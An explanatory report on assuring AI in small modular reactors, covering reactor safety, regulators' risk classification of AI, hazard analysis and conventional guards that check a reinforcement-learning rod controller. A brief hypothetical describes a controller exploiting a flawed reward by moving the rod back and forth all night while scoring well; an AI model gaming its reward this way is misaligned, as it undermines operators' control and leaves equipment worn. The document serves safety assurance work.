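# Security and reliability assurance for AI in small modular reactors and other advanced nuclear applications

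## Small modular reactors, their control systems and the uses of AI

A small modular reactor (SMR) is a nuclear reactor that produces up to about 300 megawatts of electricity, perhaps a third of the output of a large modern unit, and is built largely from factory-made modules shipped to the site. Engineers call the smallest kinds microreactors. Governments and companies want SMRs for electricity, industrial steam and district heating, often in places where a large plant would be impractical. Many developers plan to run them with fewer people than a large plant employs, sometimes from a distant control room, and hope to use artificial intelligence (AI) to monitor the equipment and, later, to help control the reactor. Assurance is the work of showing, by argument and evidence, that such a system is reliable and secure enough for its job. Nuclear engineers have long experience of assuring pumps,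 relays and conventional software, but much less of assuring software whose behaviour comes from data.

### How an SMR differs from a large plant

The 300-megawatt figure comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose *Small modular reactors* (2025) counts more than 80 designs and concepts for single- and multi-module plants. The label is also used for some larger reactors. Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA flags leading SMR projects* notes that the Rolls-Royce SMR would produce 470 megawatts, and that designs range from scaled-down versions of today's water-cooled reactors to reactors cooled by gas, liquid metal or molten salt. Eight of the fifteen designs furthest along in mid-2025 were pressurised water reactors. Most designs of that type now put the core and the steam generators inside a single vessel, which eliminates the large coolant pipes and much of the risk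 of a pipe break.

SMRs also make more use of passive safety features, which rely on gravity, natural circulation or pressure differences instead of pumps. The IAEA's *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024), by the agency's panel of outside experts, adds that SMRs hold less radioactive material and that some passive systems tend to fail gradually, while active ones can fail abruptly. On that basis, some designers claim a core damage frequency (the calculated rate of accidents that severely damage the fuel) about a tenth of the panel's benchmark for future large plants, which is one such accident in 100,000 years of operation. The same panel warned in the 1990s that numbers much smaller than its benchmark would be hard to validate, which remains true.

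A lower hazard allows reactors to be built closer to people. X-energy, a US developer, expects its gas-cooled Xe-100 to need an emergency planning zone of 400 metres, against 16 kilometres for a conventional US plant, according to World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026). A single plant can also house several modules; NuScale, another US company, offers plants with up to twelve modules of 77 megawatts each, as Nuclear Engineering International (2026) reports.

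Small plants cost more per unit of electricity, and staffing is a large part of the difference. Suppose an operating crew costs $10 million a year (an invented figure). At a 1,000-megawatt plant that runs 90 per cent of the time, that cost is spread over 7.9 million megawatt-hours, or about $1.30 each. At a 100-megawatt plant with the same crew and running time, it is nearly $13. The developer can shrink the crew, share it among several modules, or move it to a distant centre serving a whole fleet, but each option relies more on machines to monitor and adjust the plant.

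Regulators have not settled how much of this they will allow. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) acknowledges that its control-room staffing rule is based on how large water-cooled plants work and could require too many or too few operators at other designs. Arigi and Eitrheim, in *Staffing in small modular reactors*, call staffing policy an open question, since some vendors plan single units and others want to run several units from one control room. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *A human reliability analysis (HRA) taxonomy for small modular reactors (SMR)* (2026) found little publicly available experience from operating SMRs and a lack of official information on how vendors intend to run future ones, so the staffing figures in vendors' brochures are plans.

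### Which SMRs exist in late 2026

Only Russia and China had put SMRs into service by July 2025, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear Energy Security Monitor Vol. 1 No. 2*. Progress elsewhere since then has been limited to permits, construction work and tests. Most of the information below comes from the IAEA's catalogue, which has data to June 2025. Information on later developments comes from World Nuclear News' *Hot testing of Chinese SMR under way* (2026), the Texas permit report and the NRC (2026).

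| Plant or design | Country | Electrical output | State | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akademik Lomonosov (floating) | Russia | 2 × 35 MW | Operating since May 2020 | Nuclear Engineering International |
| HTR-PM, gas-cooled | China | 200 MW from two modules | Operating since 2023 | Nuclear Engineering International |
| ACP100 (Linglong One) | China | 125 MW | Hot tests in October 2026; fuel loading planned within the year | World Nuclear News |
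| BREST-OD-300, lead-cooled | Russia | 300 MW | Under construction, for 2028–29 | Nuclear Engineering International |
| RITM-200M (floating) | Russia | 50 MW | Under construction, for 2030 | Nuclear Engineering International |
| CAREM | Argentina | 32 MW | Construction suspended in late 2024 | Nuclear Engineering International |
| Darlington, BWRX-300 | Canada | 290 MW | Under construction, for 2030 | ExchangeMonitor, Nuclear Engineering International |
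| Clinch River, BWRX-300 | US | 290 MW | Construction permit, 2026 | NRC |
| Long Mott, Xe-100 | US | 4 × 80 MW | Construction permit, November 2026 | World Nuclear News |

A US construction permit does not guarantee that a plant will be built or run. Dow, the chemical company that would own Long Mott, has not decided whether to build it and would still need a separate operating licence. The Tennessee Valley Authority has given no construction date for Clinch River, according to T&D World's *TVA Receives Construction Permit for Clinch River BWRX-300 Advanced Nuclear Reactor*.

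A presidential order set the goal of having three test reactors critical by 4 July 2026, meaning that each would sustain a chain reaction. Antares Nuclear's Mark-0 was the first of the Department of Energy's pilot projects to do so, in what World Nuclear News' *First criticality for US microreactor under DOE programme* (2026) describes as a zero-power demonstration. On the day of the deadline, Aalo Atomics' reactor became the fourth to go critical, as World Nuclear News' *Criticality for fourth US microreactor to meet 4 July deadline* (2026) reported. By late November, Freedom Bunker's *Seven Down, Three To Go* (2026) counted seven new designs, all of them physics tests. At zero power the chain reaction sustains itself but makes almost no heat, so these tests provide almost no evidence of how a reactor behaves while it feeds a grid. Antares has already dismantled Mark-0 and plans to run its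 successor at full electrical power for six months in 2027.

Very few years of operating data exist for SMRs, and most designs have none, so the data used to train AI models to run them will come largely from simulators.

### Control, protection and the layers behind them

Nuclear designers organise safety around three functions, listed in IAEA training slides as control of reactivity, removal of heat from the fuel and confinement of radioactive material. Controlling reactivity means controlling the chain reaction, in which splitting atoms release neutrons that split other atoms. Control rods absorb neutrons, so pushing them in slows the reaction and pulling them out speeds it up.

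Cooling has to continue after the chain reaction stops, because the fission products keep decaying and giving off heat. A reactor that produces 100 megawatts of electricity produces roughly 320 megawatts of heat. By the standard approximation, it still gives off about 20 megawatts just after shutdown, about 3 megawatts an hour later and a little over 1 megawatt after a day. Passive cooling in an SMR has to remove this decay heat, and it can do so largely because the amount is small. Confinement depends on a series of barriers: the metal cladding around the fuel, the reactor vessel and its piping, and the containment structure outside.

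A reactor has separate control and protection systems. The *control system* keeps the reactor at the desired power and temperature in normal operation. It continuously compares measurements with targets and adjusts rods, pumps and valves to correct any difference. The *protection system* shuts the reactor down when a measured quantity, such as power or pressure, passes a set limit. It typically has several redundant channels, each with its own sensors, and combines their outputs by voting so that one broken sensor can neither cause nor prevent a shutdown.

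A *trip* is a rapid shutdown, automatic or manual. A *demand* is an occasion on which the protection system has to act. A control system creates a demand if it drives the reactor towards a limit. Faults in a control system tend to become apparent quickly because the system is always running. A protection system may go years without a demand and must then work at once, which is a good reason to keep it simple enough to test thoroughly.

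This arrangement is based on *defence in depth*, the use of successive independent layers of protection so that no single failure leads to a release of radioactivity. *Assessment of Defence in Depth* (Yllera, 2017) traces the five levels now in use to a 1988 IAEA report. The first level prevents faults through good design and careful operation, and the second detects and corrects any that occur. The third uses safety systems to handle the accidents that designers planned for, the fourth limits the damage if the core melts anyway, and the fifth is off-site emergency response. The IAEA's expert panel holds that all five remain valid for SMRs, though some designers may be able to show that a core melt is not credible and reduce the fourth. IAEA guidance of this kind is firmer about independence between the levels, which it treats as crucial while acknowledging that it will be hard to achieve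 in some SMR designs.

*Common-cause failure* undermines independence. It is the failure of several supposedly independent items from one shared cause, such as the same software fault. For example, two shutdown channels, either of which can do the job alone, might each fail on one demand in 1,000. If they fail independently, both fail together once in a million demands. But if one in twenty of each channel's failures has a cause that disables both, the pair fails about once in 20,000 demands. That is fifty times as often, even though each channel's own failure rate is unchanged.

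The panel judged that SMRs might be more exposed to common-cause failures than large plants, because modules on one site face the same earthquake or flood and may share a control room or a pool. If a regulator has set the emergency zone on the assumption that only one module fails, a common-cause failure invalidates that assumption. Learned software could also cause such failures, because a factory that ships identical modules will probably ship identical copies of the trained model, and an input that causes an error in one copy will cause the same error in the others.

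### The kinds of AI, and how learned software differs

Most AI in use today is machine learning, in which a training program adjusts a model's many numerical parameters until its outputs fit a set of examples or score well on some measure. Four uses of AI recur in nuclear plants and proposals.

*Learned fault detection* uses a model trained on sensor readings from healthy equipment to flag departures from the usual pattern. A typical target is a coolant pump whose vibration no longer matches its speed and temperature. An early warning lets the plant repair the pump during a planned shutdown.

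A *digital twin* is a computer model of a particular plant that is kept up to date with measurements from that plant. Purdue University in Indiana completed one in 2023 for PUR-1, its small research reactor. Purdue's *At Indiana's only nuclear reactor, engineers conduct the first experiments* describes a simulation that combines physics with learned components, takes live readings and makes predictions that can inform operators. One learned algorithm predicted changes in an indicator of how steadily the reactor produces power, with a reported accuracy of 99 per cent. This is a good result for a research reactor, but PUR-1's output is only about that of ten microwave ovens. Its fuel and water barely warm up, so the data show little of the interaction between temperature and power that dominates a commercial reactor's behaviour.

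*Reinforcement learning* trains a controller by trial and error, usually in simulation. The engineer defines a reward, for example for staying close to the requested power with little rod movement, and the training program searches for controller parameters that earn a high reward. Load following, in which a plant adjusts its output to match grid demand, is a natural candidate for this method.

*Language-model assistants* use models trained on vast amounts of text to answer questions in ordinary language. In a nuclear plant, their obvious use is to find the right paragraph in large collections of procedures, drawings and licensing records.

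Learned models get their behaviour from training data rather than from rules written by an engineer. A conventional power controller might contain a rule such as "if power is more than 1 per cent below target, withdraw the rod by one step". A reviewer can trace this rule to a requirement, and a tester can try values on both sides of the 1 per cent threshold. In a neural network, the most common kind of learned model, the same behaviour is spread over thousands or millions of parameters, and no single parameter corresponds to the rule. If the training data never included a stuck valve, a reviewer cannot find that gap by reading the code.

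Learned models can also produce wrong outputs that look plausible. A broken conventional program often stops, freezes or gives a value that is obviously out of range. A learned model given an *out-of-distribution input*, one unlike its training data, will usually still produce a sensible-looking number, and its past accuracy is then a poor guide to whether that number is correct. A language model may give a correctly formatted number for a valve that the plant does not have.

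Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that it does what the plant needs. Verification requires a written specification, but nobody can write a complete one for a task such as recognising a pump that is about to fail, which is why people turned to machine learning. Training examples take the place of the missing specification, and they are only as complete as the plant's history or the simulator's physics.

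These differences can be overstated. Conventional software also has faults and incomplete specifications. Once engineers freeze a network's parameters, it normally gives the same output for the same input. The difficulty is predicting its outputs for all the inputs that a plant can produce.

### What plants use now

So far, the nuclear industry has deployed AI most widely for work with documents. In August 2026 the company Atomic Canyon and several industry groups made an assistant called NIVA available to the groups' member plants across the US commercial fleet, according to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026). NIVA answers workers' typed questions by searching the plant's own servers. Nuclear Engineering International adds that the industry piloted it for six months and that early users included Constellation Energy, which runs 21 reactors. SMR developers buy similar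 tools for design work, and some use AI to draft licensing documents. NuScale's supplier claims that its assistant cuts search time by up to 80 per cent and traces each answer to a controlled source. The figure comes from a proof of concept, and the companies published it themselves.

The opinion writer Steve Saunders gives a more alarming account in Fierce Network's *Unregulated nuclear AI is here*. He states that four US reactors already have AI "in live operational environments": two at Constellation, one at the California utility PG&E and one at Purdue. He gives no source, but readers can look up what the systems do.

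PG&E has introduced an AI document-retrieval service in stages at the Diablo Canyon plant, according to Gizmode's *For the first time artificial intelligence is being used*. Purdue University has a digital twin of its PUR-1 reactor. The twin provides advice and predictions, although the university also uses the reactor itself as a test bed for remote and autonomous control.

Constellation's case is the most interesting and the least certain. Saunders mentions predictive maintenance, fuel-cycle optimisation and the monitoring of temperatures inside the core. The last two probably refer to ThermalLimits.ai, which Blue Wave AI Labs developed with Constellation and Southern Nuclear, though no published account confirms this. A September 2025 news item, carried with the American Nuclear Society's *ANS Winter Conference*, describes it as a tool for forecasting how close the fuel in a boiling water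 reactor will come to its thermal limits, the most heat it may safely produce.

The claim is true in a weak sense. The software is in use at operating reactors, but none of the identifiable systems moves a control rod or trips a reactor. They can still cause harm. An engineer who relies on an optimistic thermal forecast could plan a rod pattern with less margin than intended, and a technician could follow a superseded procedure that a search tool ranked first. In both cases, a person has a chance to catch the error, and a protection system that does not depend on the forecast provides a second check. A controller that acts directly on the reactor removes the human check.

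### The example plant

The worked examples from here on use a hypothetical plant of that more ambitious kind, a single water-cooled SMR of 100 megawatts electric on a grid with a lot of wind power. When the wind rises, the grid operator asks the plant to reduce its output, sometimes to as little as half of full power.

An AI power controller follows these requests by moving one control rod. Engineers trained it by reinforcement learning in a simulator and froze its parameters before installation. Every ten seconds it reads the requested output, the reactor's power, the coolant temperature and pressure, and the rod's position, then selects one of three actions: a small step in, a small step out, or no movement. It makes about 3.2 million selections a year. The conventional control system still controls the other rods, the pumps and the turbine valves, and the small crew on shift can return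 the AI's rod to conventional control at any time.

Xenon-135, a fission product that strongly absorbs neutrons, complicates this task. For some hours after a reduction in power, it builds up in the fuel and lowers the power further. The right movement therefore depends on the past day's operation as well as the present reading. Conventional controllers can manage this, and French plants have used them to follow load for decades. The developer of the example plant hopes AI will make control smoother and require less attention from the crew.

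A conventional protection system with its own sensors and no learned parts backs up the AI. If power, temperature or pressure passes its limit, the protection system drops every rod, including the one that the AI moves, and passive cooling then removes the decay heat. An AI that withdraws its rod too far places a demand on this system, and if the system works, the result is a reactor trip and some lost revenue. The protection system does not act if the AI moves the rod back and forth all night without exceeding a limit, and the crew may notice only when the drive mechanism wears out.

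## Deciding how much safety may depend on the AI

The developer of the example plant could use AI for many functions besides moving a control rod, such as finding maintenance procedures or tripping the reactor. The programs for these two functions might contain similar neural networks, but an error in the first may waste ten minutes of a technician's time, while an error in the second could let an accident develop. Engineers therefore classify each function before they design the AI for it. The class depends on what the AI can affect, how much it does without a person's approval, and whether anyone would notice an error. A higher class requires more evidence, and classifying a function sometimes shows that a conventional program is the better choice.

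### The three regulators' grid

The NRC and its counterparts in Britain and Canada, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), set out shared principles in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). They state at the front that the paper represents neither requirements nor guidance. Following it earns a developer no approval, and if one of the three accepts an AI system, the others may still make their own assessment. The paper is most useful as a preview of the questions that reviewers are likely to ask. Its advice covers five areas:

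- **Existing engineering principles.** Use the simplest technology that will do the job, and find out where current nuclear standards fit the AI and where they leave gaps.
- **Human and organisational factors.** Decide which tasks people keep, how they would recognise a fault and how they would take over.
- **Architecture.** Draw a clear boundary around the AI, limit its inputs and outputs with conventional systems, and monitor it.
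- **Lifecycle management.** Keep control of data and versions, and watch for changes that make the training data unrepresentative.
- **Documentation.** Record how the AI can fail and why the plant can accept the consequences.

The regulators acknowledge that no method exists to quantify the probability that an AI component will fail, so much of the assurance has to come from the system around it.

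They sort AI systems on a grid. One axis is the significance of a failure and the other is the AI's autonomy.

| | AI informs or assists people | AI acts, with a person supervising or with little human intervention |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure could significantly affect safety or security** | Region three: tools that help to design or maintain safety systems | Region four: AI-optimised control and protection algorithms |
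| **Failure has minimal or no effect** | Region one: most freedom to deploy | Region two: less time for people to correct faults |

The applications in the top row differ in whether a person has time to check the output before the plant uses it. An engineer can spend a week checking an AI-assisted calculation for a safety valve, although an error the engineer misses may stay hidden for years. The power controller makes 3.2 million selections a year, and nobody can check them before the plant uses them.

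A system in the bottom row can still affect safety. The regulators give the example of an AI that has no connection to a plant's protection system. It analyses turbine maintenance data and recommends dropping some of the maintenance. The turbine then trips more often, each turbine trip can trip the reactor, and the protection system has to act more often than its designers intended.

The grid puts a controller that moves one rod in small steps in the same column as one that runs the whole plant. A developer choosing between those designs needs a finer scale.

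### Autonomy, impact and detectability

Adelard, a British safety consultancy, developed such a scale under contract to ONR. It appears in the *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) and a companion report, *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026). On its web page *Artificial intelligence (AI)*, ONR presents the route map as suggestions for a programme of work, so the method has no regulatory force yet. It is still the most detailed method available specifically for nuclear AI.

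Adelard distinguishes four levels of autonomy and gives each a relative risk:

| Level | What the AI does | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Supplies information that people may use in a decision | Low |
| Advice | Suggests actions, which a person must review and accept | Low |
| Limited control | Takes simple actions of limited scope, such as moving one actuator, while an operator can intervene | Medium |
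| Full autonomy | Plans complex sequences of actions across several systems, with little oversight | High |

These ratings are only a starting point. Adelard warns that an advisory system could still pose a high risk if it might mislead operators during a critical operation.

A further table combines the effect of a failure on the plant's safety functions with the chance of noticing it:

| | No impact (non-safety) | Minor impact (safety-related) | Significant impact (safety-critical) |
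|---|---|---|---|
| **Failures detectable** | Low | Low | Medium |
| **Failures undetectable** | Low | Medium | High |

A failure is detectable if conventional monitors would catch it or a person would find it obvious, at the time or soon after. Undetectable failures include outputs that are plausible but wrong and those that only a lengthy analysis would show to be wrong. Such an error probably goes unnoticed until it starts to affect other equipment. For example, instruments show the problem within minutes if the power controller withdraws its rod while power is already high. But if the controller's estimate of the xenon left over from the previous evening is slightly off, its rod movements may look reasonable for hours.

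When a failure would have a minor impact, the developer can lower the rating from medium to low by making the failure easy to notice, without improving the AI itself.

Risk assessments normally combine the severity of a failure with its frequency. For a pump, an engineer can estimate frequency by dividing the number of recorded failures by the years of operation. Adelard leaves frequency out because engineers have no good way to estimate how often an AI will meet an out-of-distribution input and fail on it. That rate may also change in service, for example after retraining on new plant data.

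This choice prevents vendors from getting a system into a lower class by citing its laboratory accuracy. But it also means an AI that errs once in ten years can be in the same cell of the table as one that errs every day. Adelard partly addresses this by warning that even a non-safety system can raise risk if it fails often enough to burden operators or other equipment.

The two tables can give different ratings for the same system, and taking the higher one is the cautious choice. Adelard also doubts that fixed levels can capture how hard an AI will be to assure, since much depends on the kind of model and how well people can understand it. The tables work best as a first screening, with the reasons for each choice recorded.

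### Four stages of deployment

Adelard proposes that the industry start with simple, less critical systems and move on as it gains experience, in four stages:

1. **Minimal safety risk.** The AI performs no safety function and cannot interfere with one. Examples are maintenance prediction, sorting of alarms and chat assistants for operators or designers.
2. **Safety-related but bounded.** The AI's errors matter, but other equipment can contain them. One example is limited control within hard limits enforced by *guards*, simple conventional devices or programs that check each output and block or replace any that breaks a fixed limit. Another is an AI trip function with a conventional system or an operator as backup.
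3. **Safety-related and hard to bound.** Conventional equipment cannot fully check the AI, but the consequences are tolerable, perhaps because the system has a safe state to fall back on. A neural network might make the decisions while a simpler set of rules holds a veto.
4. **Safety-critical.** A failure would significantly affect a safety function, and the developer must show that using AI lowers the overall risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Adelard expects restrictions here, such as a ban on full autonomy without effective human supervision.

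Adelard recommends developing and trialling assurance methods for AI with up to limited control before tackling full autonomy. According to the companion report, this is because engineers can list everything an AI might do when it controls one actuator, but probably cannot when it plans sequences of actions across several systems, let alone list which sequences are safe. Without a list of safe sequences, a monitor can respond only after the plant has entered a bad state. For now, this largely confines full autonomy to uses with no safety significance or with firm physical limits, such as a robot in an enclosed space.

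The example plant's developer is ahead of Adelard's timetable for AI in the nuclear industry. Adelard places the industry early in a first phase of research, which lasts one or two years. It expects regulators to accept the first low-integrity AI systems in the second phase, within about five years, and places AI in control rooms in a third phase, which runs to ten years. ONR (2026) has since reported on a seven-month trial with industry, but the trial covered computer vision and data classification, so a developer who wants an AI to move a control rod will find few precedents.

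### Hazard analysis for a learned component

Classification requires a list of the ways the AI could cause harm. Engineers compile this list through hazard analysis, in which they divide the system into parts and work out what would happen if each one behaved incorrectly.

In a hazard and operability study, one established method, a team applies guidewords such as "more", "less" and "other" to each flow of material or data. For example, if the power controller reads the coolant temperature, "more" and "less" prompt the team to ask what the AI would do if the reading were too high or too low. "Other" might lead them to consider a reading from the wrong sensor.

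Another method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, starts from the controller's actions. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) applies it to systems that contain machine learning. For each action, the analyst asks whether harm could follow if the controller omits it, gets it wrong, mistimes it, takes it out of sequence, continues it too long or stops it too soon. Applied to the power controller, these questions give the following unsafe control actions:

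| Error | Example | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted | The grid asks for less power and the rod stays still | Output stays above the request |
| Wrong | The rod steps out when power is already too high | Power rises towards the trip limit |
| Mistimed | The rod steps out to offset xenon that has already begun to decay | Power overshoots hours after the request |
| Out of sequence | The rod steps out before the turbine valves open | Coolant temperature and pressure rise |
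| Too long | The rod keeps stepping out after power reaches the target | The reactor trips |
| Too short | The rod stops stepping in while power is still high | Power settles above the request |

The analyst then looks for causes. The grid request might be out of date, a sensor might have drifted, or the plant might have entered a state that the simulator never produced. The reward might also be flawed. If the engineers didn't penalize rod movement, the AI may move the rod back and forth all night and still earn a high reward.

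Adelard holds that a learned model's behaviour is difficult to trace, which undermines any claim to have found every hazard. Analysts can work around this problem for the power controller because it has only three possible outputs. They can assume that any of the three might follow any input and then calculate the worst sequence. If the AI steps the rod out at every opportunity, it makes 360 steps an hour, and analysts can use a physics model to calculate the consequences without any knowledge of the network. The calculation does not predict when the AI would do this. No comparable calculation exists for a language model, because its possible outputs are practically unlimited.

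Adelard describes the rest of the problem in medical terms. A gap in the training data may cause a pathology, such as a steady bias at low power. That pathology may produce a symptom, such as more rod movement than usual, but some pathologies have no visible symptoms. Adelard calls for research to build a broad catalogue of pathologies, with matching guidewords. Until one exists, each team has to compile its own and should expect it to be incomplete.

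The analysis must also cover the people, data, suppliers and equipment around the software, because much of the harm is indirect. For example, a fault detector that checks 200 components every hour and raises a false alarm once in 10,000 checks produces about 175 false alarms a year. If the plant has four real faults a year and the detector finds them all, about 98 per cent of its alarms are false, and the crew may stop paying attention to it.

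Repeated demands on the protection system increase risk in a way that is harder to see. Suppose reduced pump maintenance raises pump-related trips from one to four every ten years, and the protection system fails on one demand in 10,000 (both figures are invented). A pump failure without a working trip would then occur once in 25,000 years instead of once in 100,000, even though the protection system itself has not changed.

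Adelard sets out three claims, one of which the developer can make for each hazard. The developer can claim that the plant can tolerate the AI's failure, that some other component or person will prevent the harm, or that the AI removes more risk than it adds. A single system may need all three claims for different hazards.

### Four uses at the example plant

The table below applies the method to four possible uses. Where it gives two ratings, the correct one depends on facts not evident from the tool's name.

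| Use | Autonomy | Impact of failure | Would anyone notice? | Rating | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure-search assistant | Information | None, if staff work from the official copy | Not always | Low | 1 |
| Pump-fault predictor | Advice | None if inspections continue, minor if it replaces them | False alarms yes, missed faults no | Low or medium | 1 or 3 |
| AI power controller | Limited control | Minor | Large errors yes, slow ones perhaps not | Medium | 2 |
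| AI trip function | Limited control | Minor with full conventional backup, significant without | False trips yes, missed trips no | Medium or high | 2 or 4 |

Assessors might disagree about how much safety depends on the procedure-search assistant. One might rate that dependence low because the technician reads the procedure and does the work. Another might object that a technician could use the assistant to find instructions for calibrating a protection channel. A superseded procedure could then leave the channel with the wrong trip limit, which puts the tool in region three of the regulators' grid. The assessors can settle this by finding out whether the assistant opens the current official document or writes its own summary, and whether staff must check the revision number before starting work. If it writes summaries, the developer could exclude safety equipment from its scope.

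The pump-fault predictor's safety class depends on the maintenance schedule. If technicians keep inspecting the pumps at the old intervals, a missed fault leaves the plant no worse off than before. If the owner cancels inspections because the predictor reports healthy pumps, a missed fault can lead to a reactor trip, with no routine inspection to catch it first. The owner might make that change years after the original assessment, so the classification should be conditional on the inspections continuing.

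Assessors are most likely to disagree about **the AI power controller**. The three regulators name AI-optimised control as a possible example of region four, where failures are significant. The developer would argue that a separate protection system stops any dangerous rise in power, so the worst result is a trip. To settle the disagreement, engineers need to simulate the worst sequence of rod movements from every state in which the AI may operate, and show that the protection system acts in time.

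They also need to check where the AI may leave the rod it controls. A rod already deep in the core has little further to fall in a trip, so it contributes less to the shutdown. If the plant's accident calculations assume a higher rod position, the AI could weaken the protection system even without sending it any signals.

For slow errors, the question is whether the controller belongs in stage 2 or stage 3. A simple counter that raises an alarm after 60 rod movements in an hour would detect continuous back-and-forth movement within ten minutes. That supports stage 2 for this fault, but a slow misjudgement of xenon needs a separate check.

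Even if the AI is given a favourable safety class, the developer still has to show that it does the job better than the conventional controllers that already follow load in France. Adelard points out that a plant that is safe for every possible AI output would be just as safe with a random number generator in control.

The AI trip function would detect patterns that precede an accident and shut the reactor down before any single measurement reached its limit. To classify it, engineers can repeat the accident analysis without it. If the conventional protection system still keeps every accident within limits, the AI is an addition and belongs in stage 2, provided that it can never block a conventional trip. If any accident exceeds a limit, the plant depends on the AI for safety and the rating is high. The class can change later if the owner relaxes a conventional trip limit because the AI usually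 trips the reactor first.

False trips matter too. If the function makes a decision every ten seconds and wrongly trips the reactor once in a million decisions, it causes about three false trips a year. Adelard notes that an increase in spurious trips could cancel the benefit of detecting faults earlier.

### "Advisory" tools and claims of non-interference

Developers have a strong incentive to call a tool advisory, because advisory tools receive a low rating. Suppose a developer changes the power controller so that it only recommends each rod movement and an operator has to press "accept". The operator now receives a recommendation every ten seconds and has to judge each one using a day's worth of xenon history before the next arrives. Nearly every operator would press "accept", so the function is in practice limited control, and its assessors should rate it as such.

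An AI system is truly "advisory" only if the operator has the time, knowledge and separate source of information needed to reject its advice. Adelard observes that owners may buy AI to speed up work or employ less skilled people, which weakens that check. A practical test is to give crews some wrong advice in a simulator and count how often they follow it. Over-reliance is a well-known problem, and a small SMR crew with several other tasks may be especially prone to it.

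The claim that an AI cannot interfere with safety functions needs the same scrutiny. Adelard asks for a tangible argument, and separate cables alone do not provide one. The AI might share a power supply, a sensor or a network with safety equipment. It might also distract the crew, change what they maintain or, like the misplaced rod, alter the plant conditions in which the protection system has to work. Each route needs its own evidence. Drawings and fault tests can cover shared equipment, alarm counts from a trial can show the burden on the crew, and rerunning the accident calculations can cover the altered plant conditions. If the developer cannot supply that evidence, the assessor should treat the AI as safety-related.

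## Limiting what the AI can do with conventional control and protection

The AI power controller gets its medium rating only if other equipment limits the effects of its errors. Nobody can prove that a neural network will choose the right rod movement in every state the plant might reach. The main design strategy is to surround the AI with conventional equipment that keeps the plant safe whatever the AI selects. The safety claim depends on that equipment, so it doesn't require such a proof.

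*AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026) explains the strategy through the three questions nuclear risk analysts ask: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? If the AI has few inputs and outputs, engineers can test it for its intended use, which helps answer the first two questions. Backup safety systems deal with the consequences. Bye, of the Norwegian research institute IFE, adds that AI engineers may be content with answers that are right 94 per cent of the time, while nuclear process control needs failure rates of around one in a million. An AI guarded by conventional control and protection systems doesn't have to meet that figure on its own.

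The developer must still prove that the AI has no other route to the plant, does not call on the protection system too often (each extra demand adds risk), and does no serious harm while it stays within the limits.

### A guarded controller, step by step

Every ten seconds, the example plant goes through the following sequence:

1. The AI proposes one of its three actions. It has no direct connection to the rod drive.
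2. The guard, a short conventional program on separate hardware, compares the proposal with fixed limits, using its own measurements of power and rod position.
3. If the proposal is within the limits, the guard passes it to the rod drive.
4. If the proposal breaks a limit, the guard blocks it and hands the rod to a backup controller. This is a conventional program that follows the grid less smoothly, but engineers can check it line by line.

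The protection system runs separately all the time. It takes no input from the AI, the guard or the backup controller, so it can trip the reactor whatever they do.

Software engineers call this kind of arrangement *runtime assurance*, because the check takes place while the system runs. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky et al., 2026) traces to a 2001 paper by Sha. Simplex pairs an unverified high-performance controller with a simpler, verified one. A decision module switches to the simpler controller when the system approaches the edge of its safe range. Engineers have since applied the architecture to aircraft flight control and to spacecraft.

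The guard has to switch to the backup controller while the backup can still recover the plant. If it switches only when power reaches its ceiling, power will still be rising while the backup inserts the rod. Engineers have to determine which states the backup can recover the plant from and set the switching limit inside that region.

The developer also needs a rule for returning control to the AI. If the AI regained control of the rod as soon as the readings returned to within limits, control might switch between the AI and the conventional controller every few minutes. The developer could first require half an hour of steady operation or an operator's approval.

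In this design, only the guard, the switch and the backup controller need rigorous verification. The guard handles just three possible proposals and a few measurements, so testers can try every proposal on both sides of every limit.

### A guard limit for the example plant

If the developer wants the guard to keep power below 105 per cent, somewhat below the protection system's trip limit, the guard needs a figure for how much a rod movement can raise power.

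Engineers measure the effect of a rod movement as *reactivity*, which is zero when the chain reaction just sustains itself and positive when it is growing. Most neutrons are prompt, meaning they appear at the moment of fission, but a small fraction appear seconds to a minute later, as certain fission products decay. *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reports a calculated delayed-neutron fraction of about 0.75 per cent for PUR-1, Purdue University's research reactor. Delayed neutrons make a reactor controllable because, when the chain reaction needs them to keep growing, their delay slows its growth. If the added reactivity equals the whole delayed fraction, prompt neutrons alone sustain the reaction and power can multiply within a fraction of a second.

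Let the rod suddenly add reactivity equal to a fraction *x* of the delayed-neutron fraction. In steady operation, the prompt neutrons fall short of sustaining the reaction by exactly the delayed fraction, and the delayed neutrons fill the gap. The step shrinks the gap to (1 − *x*) of its former size, while the supply of delayed neutrons has not yet had time to change. The same supply can now support a larger chain reaction, so power jumps almost at once by a factor of about

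1 / (1 − *x*).

From 90 per cent power, the jump stays below 105 per cent if 90 / (1 − *x*) is less than 105, so *x* must be below 0.143. From 100 per cent power, *x* must be below 0.048. A rod movement that is acceptable at 90 per cent power can therefore be three times the full-power limit.

After the jump, the higher power creates more of the fission products that emit delayed neutrons, so power keeps rising. With the delayed-neutron data for PUR-1 and no temperature feedback, the standard kinetics equations give about 148 per cent power ten seconds after a step of 0.143 from 90 per cent, and about 116 per cent after a step of 0.048 from full power. The AI makes its next selection only after those ten seconds, so a guard that limited only the jump would allow movements that trip the reactor.

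| Power before the step | Maximum *x* for the jump alone | Maximum *x* to stay below 105 per cent for ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 0.143 | 0.049 |
| 100 per cent | 0.048 | 0.016 |

The calculation assumes that the reactor starts in steady operation, that the rod moves instantly and that nothing else affects the reaction. A real rod takes time to move, so power jumps less sharply. In a water-cooled power reactor, the fuel and water also warm up as power rises, which normally reduces reactivity and slows the rise. Leaving out these effects makes the limits cautious for a rod step, but not for every event. If the turbine valves open and cooler water returns to the core, reactivity rises without any rod movement. If power is already rising when the AI requests an outward rod step, the step adds to the reactivity already present.

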